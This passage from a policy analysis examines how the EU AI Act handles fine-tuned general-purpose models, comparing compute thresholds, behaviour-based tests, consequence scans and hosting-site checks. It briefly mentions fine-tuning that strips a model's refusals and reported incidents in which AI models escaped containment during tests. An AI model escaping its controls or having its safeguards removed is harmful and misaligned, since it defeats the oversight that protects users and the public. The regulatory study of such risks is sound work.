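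After release, the provider has fewer options. Those in the same measure include changing the licence, restricting access, and withdrawing or recalling the model. These steps could slow the spread of the original, but they would not remove the altered copy from the operator's computers.

The provider may not have to report the disinformation campaign as a serious incident either. The Code sets a deadline for the first report according to the harm:

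- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

These deadlines apply even if the provider's model was only indirectly involved, which could include incidents involving an altered copy. But a campaign that misleads voters fits the list only if it infringes rules on fundamental rights, and many campaigns would not. It is also unclear whether much more dramatic events must be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the July 2026 incident in which its models broke out of a test and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

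The Code is voluntary, and Meta, for example, declined to sign it in July 2025. A provider that does not sign must still comply with Article 55, but it can propose its own way of doing so, and the article is much less specific about fine-tuning than the Code.

### Who answers for a modification that creates no new model

The original provider has to assess its own model, but it is much less clear whether it also has to answer for the altered copy. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible when a modification is too small to create a new model. Orrick thinks the implication is that the original provider is responsible, even though it did not make the change.

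There is a good argument that the original provider should remain responsible. The Act's duties last for the model's lifecycle, and if the modification has not created a new model, the altered copy is in some sense still the old one. The original provider also knows the model best. Orrick adds that if nobody updates the documentation after fine-tuning, the people who use the altered model may not learn about its new biases and risks.

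However, the guidelines contain an argument against it. The Commission counts later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of a model's lifecycle. It adds that "different considerations apply" when another actor modifies the model, but the only question it discusses is when that actor becomes a provider. On this reading, the altered copy in the example is not a new model, but it is not clearly part of the original model's lifecycle either.

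Drawing on the EU's Blue Guide, Orrick suggests an exception for a modifier who puts the altered model on the market under its own name or trademark. That would make the modifier in the example responsible, because it renamed the model. But people who publish fine-tuned models nearly always rename them. If a new name were enough, a large share of the people who upload models to Hugging Face could become providers, whereas the Commission expects very few modifiers to become providers. So the exception is unlikely to apply as widely as Orrick's wording suggests.

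Even if the original provider is responsible, it may not know what the modifier has done. Orrick notes that the Act does not oblige modifiers to tell the provider anything, and advises providers to require disclosure in their contracts, along with audit rights, limits on fine-tuning, and compensation if the provider is fined because of the customer's breach. A provider can negotiate such terms with a bank that wants a private copy, but not with an anonymous person who downloads the weights. A modifier who intends to spread disinformation would ignore the licence.

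Strict licence terms can also cause providers of ordinary open-weight models to lose an exemption. The Act exempts these providers from some documentation duties if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on election disinformation might qualify, but a duty to report every fine-tuning run might not.

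When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, the provider keeps control of the weights, so the Commission may treat the provider rather than the customer as the modifier. Article 55 would then cover the altered model, however little compute the fine-tuning used.

Where the same 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training took place could therefore determine whether a provider is clearly responsible for it or nobody is. A provider that publishes its weights may have less legal responsibility for modifications than one that sells fine-tuning.

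### Whether the modifier has any duties as a provider

Under the one-third rule, the modifier in the example has no provider obligations. But the Commission could still apply its underlying "significant change" test. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide by compliance professionals (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), treats this test as the overriding one. It cites the researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who say that fine-tuning a model, or jailbreaking it by changing its parameters, can be a substantial modification.

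A regulator could argue that the example meets this test, because the modifier removed a highly capable model's refusals and trained it to manipulate voters. The modifier could reply that the model was already very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model added little to the persuasiveness of leading commercial models, so any gain in capability might be small. The regulator would then have to rely on the change in what the model tends to do.

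The Commission's argument about foreseeability makes the case harder. An original provider can easily foresee, at least in general terms, that someone might fine-tune its model for propaganda, which supports leaving the assessment with the provider even though the modifier intends the harm.

A modifier that is not running a business might also not count as a provider. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives a model away to attract customers would probably qualify, but a hobbyist or a covert political group might not, however dangerous the model is.

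If the Commission did decide that the modifier was a provider, the modifier would take on all the duties that come with a systemic-risk model, even if it was outside the EU. A modifier outside the EU would also need to appoint a representative inside it, which an operator in Moscow is unlikely to do.

The duties would be much lighter for an ordinary general-purpose model. Recital 109 limits them to the modification itself, and the exemption for open licences removes most of those that remain. A modifier who qualified for the exemption would need only a copyright policy and a public summary of the new training data. For a propaganda model, the summary might mention that the data came from a state news agency, but the modifier would not have to assess what the model could do.

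Endal and colleagues suggest that cautious businesses keep records of every modification, even when the law may not require it. The advice is sensible for the firms they work with, which want to avoid fines and often need the records for other reasons, but people who modify models for disinformation have no such incentive.

### Rules that depend on purpose or output

Other rules can apply to the modifier or operator regardless of how much compute they used. Article 25 of the AI Act covers AI systems, which are products built from models, rather than the models themselves. Under it, someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider.

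CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The company only writes prompts and connects the chatbot to a set of CVs, but it still becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chatbot a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk.

The list also includes systems meant to influence elections or how people vote, if people are directly exposed to the output. A chatbot built to argue with voters would therefore be high-risk, with duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. But the EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027. They may also not cover a modifier who uploads only the weights, because a model needs other components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system.

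Purpose can also be hard to establish. CERRE finds it unclear whether a company crosses the line when its staff use a general assistant to summarise job candidates' CVs but do the ranking themselves. A political party whose staff use one to improve leaflets would raise the same doubt. CERRE also notes that general-purpose systems are usually not initially assessed for a particular purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a later change.

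The Act also bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban covers use as well as supply, so it can apply to the operator. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator might struggle to prove this for a chatbot that shifts opinions by a few points and whose effect mostly fades within months.

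Transparency rules are easier to apply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that since 2 August chatbots have had to tell people they are talking to an AI, and that deepfakes need labels. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that the provider of a system must build in the notice and add machine-readable marks to the output, and that whoever uses the system must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

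The operator in the example would break these rules by presenting the articles as the work of human journalists. The Act makes an exception for text that a person has reviewed and takes editorial responsibility for, so the operator could claim to be the editor of its fake newspaper. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A student who makes a deepfake of a classmate would therefore have no duty under the Act to label it, though other laws may punish the student.

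National authorities would handle most of these cases, because the AI Office enforces the transparency rules only when the same company provides both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing.

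For sexual deepfakes, the EU has gone beyond labelling. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit material of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban clearly covers a website that undresses people in uploaded photographs. It is less clear whether it covers a person who publishes only a LoRA adapter trained on someone's face, because an adapter is a small part of a model, not a complete system.

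The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, avoids this difficulty by making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition covers programs and electronic information "made or adapted" for this purpose, which describes a fine-tuned image model or an adapter well. Prosecutors do not need to know how much compute the training took, who counts as the provider, or whether anyone has yet made an image.

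A rule like this works because nobody has a legitimate reason to optimise a model for such images. But a model optimised to persuade could help a health service encourage vaccination or a charity raise money, so an offence covering all such models would also cover useful work. Lawmakers would have to define the forbidden purpose much more narrowly, and prosecutors would have to prove that the model was optimised for it.

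A modifier can also be liable under product liability law, since the Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available counts as a manufacturer. A court could therefore hold a modifier liable for a defective model even if the modifier has no duties under the one-third rule.

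But the directive will do little about disinformation. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It covers only medically recognised psychological harm, so the victim of a sexual deepfake might have a claim, but a voter who believed a false story would not. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include many of the altered models on public hubs.

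### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists its main powers: it can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. A spokesperson said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

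These powers apply to providers. In the example, the Commission could ask the original provider whether it had tested for fine-tuning attacks, and could fine that provider if it had neglected its duties. The Commission could order the modifier to take down the altered weights only after establishing that the modifier was a provider, probably under the "significant change" test.

None of the enforcement steps the Commission has publicised so far appears to concern a modified model. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. He adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September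 and puts the number of companies at more than 30.

The Commission later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wants to know about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are about what companies do with their own models.

The Commission also depends heavily on what providers tell it. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including how much compute they have used. For small modifications, there may be no claim to check, because a modifier who is not a provider does not have to declare anything. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints about AI systems, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on a model and want to report its provider. None of these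 channels seems designed for reporting someone who has altered a model and published the result.

### When the original model never had a systemic-risk assessment

The example so far began with a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, so its provider had at least assessed the systemic risk once. Many models that people fine-tune are below that threshold, including the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example. Unless the Commission designates such a model, Article 55 does not apply to it, and its provider does not have to test for manipulation, monitor altered copies or report serious incidents.

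If someone fine-tunes that model for disinformation with a millionth of its training compute, neither they nor the model's original provider has to assess the result for systemic risk. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was voluntary. The Code's safety chapter would not require an assessment either, because it applies only to models with systemic risk. The Code's chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would provide such models.

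The Commission can close this gap in individual cases by designating a model under Article 51(1)(b). To judge whether the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on tests, including how easily it adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works and what tools it can use
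- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it
- the number of registered end-users

The adaptability criterion is useful because it would let the Commission consider how cheap fine-tuning could change a model. The number of registered users is less useful for open-weight models, since people can download the weights and run them at home without registering with anyone.

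The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a risky model has 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the panel discussed what its first work on harmful manipulation, cyber risk and other areas should cover. The panel could base an alert on an experiment or evidence of real misuse without knowing how much compute a modifier had used. There is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert or that the Commission has designated any model.

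The Commission would also have to decide which version to designate. If it chose the altered one, someone would have to count as its provider, which again raises the question of whether a small modification creates a new model. If it chose the original, the company that trained it would have to start assessing systemic risk as soon as it learned of the decision, and could not ask for a reassessment for at least six months. That might be unfair to a company whose model is safe as released, although the ease of altering a model is arguably one of its risks.

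Most models fine-tuned for propaganda are probably too weak to qualify for designation. Designation is better suited to a model that is just below the compute threshold but has become exceptionally good at hacking or biology through fine-tuning.

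## Whether to keep, lower or replace the compute trigger

Defenders of compute thresholds treat compute as a rough measure of risk. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, call it a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it might cause. They want a threshold to act as a first filter that picks out, with little effort, the few models a regulator should look at closely. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The regulator would then use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs.

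Heim and Koessler accept that tests for dangerous capabilities track risk better than compute does, but such tests are harder to run and come too late to serve as a first filter.

They would also exclude fine-tuning from the count. The scaling laws that connect compute with performance describe only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to total compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Downstream developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so remeasuring the total each time would be impractical.

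These are good reasons not to add fine-tuning to the total, but they do not show that fine-tuning leaves the risk unchanged. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The argument about timing is also weaker for modifications. Early warning helps a regulator when a pre-training run will take months, but a fine-tuning run may take an afternoon, and the modifier can test the model before and after fine-tuning because the original already exists. The remaining argument for a compute trigger is that compute is easy to calculate, which matters a lot when there are so many modifiers.

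Heim also contributed to a Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues, published a year later. Erben and colleagues keep the compute filter but concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because models now gain from reasoning at length and from training on other models' output. They depart from the earlier advice on fine-tuning and would by default count all computation that directly contributes to updating a released model's weights. They warn that any definition of which computation counts gives developers a reason to choose methods that fall outside it.

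Erben and colleagues suggest raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that it identifies only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A higher threshold would save the AI Office work, but it would also widen the gap for fine-tuning. The law would no longer presume systemic risk in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, like the one in the disinformation example. Unless the Commission designated that model, neither its provider nor a modifier would have to assess how dangerous fine-tuning could make it.

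They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This check is meant to catch developers who under-report, but it would also flag a model that fine-tuning had greatly improved, though not one that had only been trained to stop refusing requests.

### Objections to a compute threshold

The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds as a whole in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, quote her observation that many techniques "dramatically improve performance but are currently completely ignored by compute thresholds". Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is a first filter, so some mistakes are acceptable. Their answer is fair for new models, since few strong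 ones take little compute, but poor for modified models, where the filter misses nearly every change that matters.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, object instead that a compute threshold breaks the principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another. It treats two equally capable models differently if one developer found a way to train with less compute. They argue that it also encourages companies and regulators to focus on calculating compute, and perhaps on gaming the figure, instead of on the risk. The think tank CERRE published the paper, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project.

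They expect the AI Office to rely less on the threshold as it gains experience, since few companies make models with systemic risk and the Office can examine each one. They contrast this with EU merger control, where simple thresholds stay useful because there are so many cases. Fine-tuning looks much more like merger control, because a regulator cannot examine tens of thousands of modified models one by one. It needs a simple rule to exclude most of them from review, even if compute is the wrong basis for that rule.

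### Lowering the limit to 15 percent

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds but improve them. They wrote mainly about an American executive order, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They proposed counting fine-tuning towards that threshold once its compute exceeds 15 percent of that used in the original training. The EU could use the same figure instead of the one-third rule.

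The figure comes from asking how much extra training reliably makes a model better. In the scaling law they use, a model's loss on test text is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.15. The loss also varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they look for a fall of 2 percent, which gives about 95 percent confidence that the model has improved. If r is the factor by which compute must grow, then

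r^(−0.15) = 0.98, so r = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15 to avoid false alarms.

The calculation is sound for more training of the same general kind, but most fine-tuning is different. The s1 experiment nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics contest using a few millionths of the model's original training compute. A model that has stopped refusing requests predicts ordinary text about as well as before. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that one method greatly improved performance with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute.

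Modifiers would measure their own compute, and regulators would have little extra work because so few modifiers would cross a 15 percent limit. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 15 percent is about $15 million. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, it is 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.25 trillion tokens, which is still 75,000 times the example's fine-tuning run. The lower limit would apply almost exclusively to retraining projects that use between 15 and 33 percent of the original training compute.

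To catch fine-tuning that removes refusals, the limit would have to be over a million times lower still. It would then cover anyone who trained that model on about two million tokens, roughly the length of fifteen novels, but it would still miss someone who removed the refusals by editing the weights directly.

Two other parts of the proposal are more useful. Pistillo and Villalobos would add up the compute from successive runs, so several modifiers in a row could no longer avoid the limit by each staying under it. They also suggest regulating any model distilled from a teacher above the threshold, however little compute the distillation took. That would cover copied skills that the Commission's count leaves out, but taken literally it could also cover a model like s1, which learned from 1,000 answers written by a Gemini model.

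### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could ignore compute and measure how differently the modified model behaves. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways to do this in their study for the Joint Research Centre.

The first compares capability profiles. Testers give both models a large set of tasks of known difficulty and work out the level each model reaches in four broad cognitive domains. They then add up the differences:

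distance = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

where C₁ to C₄ are the original model's levels and C₁′ to C₄′ the modified model's. Suppose the original scores 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5, and heavy retraining raises these to 4.3, 3.9, 3.0 and 2.8. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.0. If the law set the limit at 0.8, the retrained model would count as new.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because the sums for successive modifications add up to the total change, provided that the modifications all move a given capability in the same direction. A regulator could therefore track the total change across a chain of modifiers. But the sum treats losses and gains alike. A fine-tune that lowered two of the original levels by 0.6 and 0.4 would also score 1.0, even though it only made the model worse.

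The other measure, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement), compares the two models' answers to multiple-choice questions one by one:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To get the observed agreement on a question, testers multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. They then average over all the questions. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has n options, it is

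expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) ÷ (n − 1)

A simpler version uses only the option that each model picks. Suppose both models answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and pick the same option on 90 of them. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.653, so

CAPA = (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two models have the same accuracy, so their capability profiles could be identical, but CAPA reflects the ten questions they answered differently.

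The version of CAPA that uses probabilities can give a model a score of zero against an exact copy of itself. This happens, for example, when a model gives the correct option 70 percent and each of three wrong options 10 percent on every question, because its observed and expected agreement are both 0.52. A regulator would therefore have to compare the modified model's score with the score that the original gets against itself.

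Pacchiardi and colleagues favour using capability profiles to decide whether a model is new, because the law defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform. They acknowledge that a profile will not detect a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks, and that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave that to future work. Without it, comparing capability profiles would probably miss fine-tuning for persuasion, and would almost by definition miss the removal of refusals.

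Testers can focus CAPA on a narrow field by choosing questions from that field. But a model may give the same multiple-choice answers as it did before fine-tuning and still behave differently when someone asks it for help with a crime.

Either the modifier or a regulator could run the tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the work to be "moderately burdensome" and suggest that regulators study a few popular fine-tuning methods, then predict the change from the amount of data or compute. They leave the limits for both measures to policymakers.

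### Adding a scan of consequences

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg reject requiring every modifier to prove by testing that the risk has not changed, because this would be too heavy a burden for small companies. They also reject relying on compute alone, because a small amount of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment. They propose keeping the one-third rule and adding a "consequence scan". A modifier would become a provider if either the compute or the scan indicated a significant change.

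The scan borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by how severe they are, how often they might happen and how hard they are to detect. A modifier would assess the new data and the intended use in the same way. Well-curated industrial data would normally pass, but hate speech would not. The scan does not depend on training, so it can also cover changes that leave the weights alone. In the paper's example, connecting a model to a company's ordinary archive raises no major risk, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency does.

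They also match the duties to the risk. A modifier would take on the duties for systemic risk only if the scan pointed to a systemic risk, and would otherwise have the lighter duties for ordinary general-purpose models.

This proposal is the only one here that would clearly cover someone who openly trains a model on propaganda. A careful company would need perhaps a few days of staff time to comply. But the modifier does the scanning, and propagandists will not report themselves, so the scan would mostly give a regulator grounds to act once somebody else had found the model.

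An honest modifier could also miss the problem that Hacker and Holweg use to justify the scan. A modifier who considered the data and the purpose but didn't test the finished model would find nothing wrong with the number sequences that made another model misaligned.

The scan could also cover too many people. Hacker and Holweg count a fine-tune on news reports as substantial if it might lead the model to falsely accuse a real person of a crime, and much ordinary text names real people. Williams and colleagues see a similar problem with a narrower rule that would apply to anyone who fine-tunes on data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because such data is hard to separate from general biology.

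### Counting users or looking at the company

Another Joint Research Centre study, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, proposes using a model's reach, meaning the number of people who interact with it directly, as a measure of systemic risk. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers would report their user numbers to the AI Office every month, unless they had only a few thousand users. A model with millions of users might face extra oversight. The reasoning is that a mediocre model can do widespread harm if enough people rely on its biased or misleading answers.

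Most companies already track user numbers, so reporting them would take little extra work. Meyers and colleagues also like them because they don't favor any particular technology and are harder to game than compute. But user numbers are known only after release, and for open-weight models they are mostly unknown even then.

The definition also fits propaganda badly. If one operator uses a model to write 90,000 articles a month, the model has one direct user, however many people read the articles. A student who makes a deepfake of a classmate is also one user. Reach would work better for a persuasive chatbot, because its targets have to talk to it, but a trigger based on reach would apply only after a great many of them had done so.

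Lawmakers could also regulate companies instead of models, using revenue, market value or number of employees. California's SB 53 already limits its heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such figures are easy to check, and a large company can afford to comply and could not avoid the rule by splitting one training run into several. Williams and colleagues nevertheless consider company size a poor proxy for risk. For modified models it may be worse than compute, since a size threshold would cover a hospital group with thousands of staff but not an anonymous person with a rented chip.

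Rules based on company size make more sense for original providers, because one company trains many models and the quality of its testing affects all of them. Such a rule could cover a large company's entire fine-tuning service without anyone having to decide whether each customer's model is new.

### The original provider first, modifiers in reserve

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with the original provider. The provider would have to consider how others might modify its model, find out which changes would make the risk unacceptable, and guard against them where it can. Worst-case fine-tuning tests would be one way to do this. A company that sells fine-tuning could also check who its customers are and watch for training on weapons data. Hacker and Holweg argue that starting with the provider makes economic sense because the original developer can usually reduce a risk more cheaply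 than a thousand companies downstream.

Regulators would meanwhile issue voluntary guidance, investigate whether modified models were involved in real harms, and hold duties for modifiers in reserve. If those duties became necessary, Williams and colleagues would apply them only to someone who modifies a model that the law already regulates and who also meets one of two conditions:

- The modifier has significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly.
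- The modifier has some other reason to believe that the change could make the risk unacceptable, such as a warning from the original provider, much better results on tasks from high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute.

The modifier would have to register with the regulator and show that the risk is still acceptable, for example because the original provider's safety argument still holds or because new safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If the original provider has shown that the model is harmless even without safeguards, the modifier could be exempt.

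Aircraft regulation works similarly. A company fitting a new wing tip to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate showing that the change is safe and compatible with the original design, but it does not have to certify the whole aircraft again. Minor changes get much less scrutiny, and a fundamental redesign may need an entirely new certificate.

Williams and colleagues suggest keeping compute as one warning sign among several, with the level set at first to perhaps a tenth of the threshold that brings original models under the law. Under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, that would be 10²⁴ FLOP. For an original model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this is 0.2 percent of the original compute, compared with 33 percent under the one-third rule. A fixed limit therefore becomes relatively stricter as the original model grows more capable, which matches the risk better.

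The approach would cover a person who strips a powerful model's refusals, and it would not affect most businesses. But if "already regulated" means a model with systemic risk, someone could still train a smaller model for propaganda without taking on any duty. The word "knowingly" also excludes a company that weakens safeguards by accident, and might discourage companies from checking whether they have done so. A regulator could address this by expecting anyone who modifies a regulated model to run a short safety test before release.

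Most of the original provider's duties also depend on its ability to watch or restrict its customers. Williams and colleagues concede that many would be impractical for open models. A provider that feared liability might forbid useful modifications or keep its weights private.

### Duties on sites that host models

Many modified models pass through a few websites. Meyers and colleagues describe commercial platforms from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and the much larger public collection on Hugging Face. Microsoft's platform has more than 1,700 models. They point out that the AI Act hardly considers such platforms. It would make little sense to treat a site as the provider of every model it hosts, because it did not train the models and could not document how they were made. But a site could warn users about dangerous models and tell them about corrected versions. Meyers and colleagues also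 caution against treating a simple repository like a commercial platform that selects what it offers.

A law could ask more of the largest sites. They could require uploaders to name the original model, and they could run the same few hundred harmful requests through every new version. This would take surprisingly little computation. At two operations per weight for each token, 300 answers of 500 tokens from a model with eight billion weights take

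2 × 8 billion × 500 × 300 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Testing 80,000 such models would take about 110 hours on one H100 chip running at half its peak speed. Chips generate text far less efficiently than that, but even at a fiftieth of that speed, the chip time would cost about $11,000 at $2 an hour. Storing the files, scoring the answers and handling disputes would probably cost more than the chip time.

The test would identify most models that no longer refuse harmful requests, many of which are advertised that way in their names, but it would miss a model trained to persuade. Some people, including safety researchers, have good reasons to use uncensored models, so a site might label these models or limit access to the most capable ones rather than delete them all. Anyone the site turned away could share the files elsewhere, as Civitai's users could if it banned deepfake adapters, but fewer people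 would come across them.

### The proposals applied to four cases

Four cases show how the proposals differ. In the first, a large hospital group fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on medical conversations for its own staff and confirms that the model still refuses harmful requests. In the second, someone uses a millionth of the original compute to make a model with systemic risk better at persuading voters. In the third, someone removes the refusals from a similar model and publishes the weights. In the fourth, which resembles Cursor's Composer 2, a company uses three times the original compute to modify a model and keeps the weights private.

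The table shows whether each proposal would likely single out the modified model or its maker. Ideally, a proposal would single out the persuasion model and the stripped model but not the hospital. The large retraining deserves at least a brief review.

| Trigger | Hospital | Persuasion | Stripped refusals | Large retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | No | No | No | Yes |
| 15 percent limit | No | No | No | Yes |
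| Distance between capability profiles | Only if general skills change a lot | Probably not | No | Probably |
| CAPA | Depends on the questions | Depends on the questions | Probably not | Probably |
| Compute limit and consequence scan | Possibly, since errors could harm patients | Yes, if someone scans honestly | Yes, if someone scans honestly | Yes |
| Reach | No | Only with a very large audience | No reliable count | Yes, if popular |
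| Size of company | Yes | Only if the modifier is large | Probably not | Yes, if large enough |
| Original provider first, modifiers in reserve | No | Yes, if the modifier has reason to expect serious risk | Yes | Yes, if the law covers the original |
| Tests by hosting sites | No | Probably not | Yes, if uploaded there | No |

No single measurement classifies all four cases correctly. The proposal by Williams and colleagues comes closest because it is based on what the modifier did and knew, but a regulator would need another way to find modifiers who don't disclose their work. Tests by hosting sites would help with the stripped model. The persuasion model is the hardest case, since its maker may publish nothing and reliable tests of persuasion need human participants.

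### What false alarms would cost

Any trigger sensitive enough to find most dangerous modifications will also flag many harmless ones. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face alone. Nobody knows how many are dangerous. Suppose it is one in a thousand, or 80, and that a trigger flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would then flag

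0.90 × 80 = 72 dangerous models
0.05 × 79,920 = 3,996 harmless models

Only one flagged model in about 57 would be dangerous. If every flagged modifier had to pay €100,000 for a full risk assessment, the total would be €407 million, or €5.7 million for each dangerous model found. Hospitals, start-ups and hobbyists who had done nothing wrong would pay most of this, and many of them would stop modifying models. Most versions of Llama are also too weak to pose a systemic risk. If only one version in ten thousand were dangerous, about one flagged model in 560 would be dangerous.

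A less sensitive trigger reduces the burden but misses more dangerous models. One that flagged 0.5 percent of the harmless models and 30 percent of the dangerous ones would raise about 400 false alarms, find 24 dangerous models and miss 56. The one-third rule is an extreme version of this choice, since it raises hardly any false alarms but finds hardly any dangerous models.

But the cost depends heavily on what happens after a model is flagged. Suppose a flagged modifier first had to run a standard safety test costing €100. If the test cleared 95 percent of the remaining harmless models and wrongly cleared 10 percent of the dangerous ones, about 200 harmless and 65 dangerous models would go on to a full assessment. The total cost would fall to about €27 million, but the test would miss seven more dangerous models. The saving would be smaller if the test made the same mistakes as the trigger.

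Cheap first steps therefore address much of the objection about cost, but they do not make dishonest people comply. If people who ignored the law made 60 of the 80 dangerous models, a trigger that relied on self-reporting would find at most 18, with the same 3,996 false alarms. Raising the duties on those who report would not find any of those 60 models. To reach them, a regulator would need tests by hosting sites, tips from users and researchers, and the power to act against a modifier whatever its compute share.
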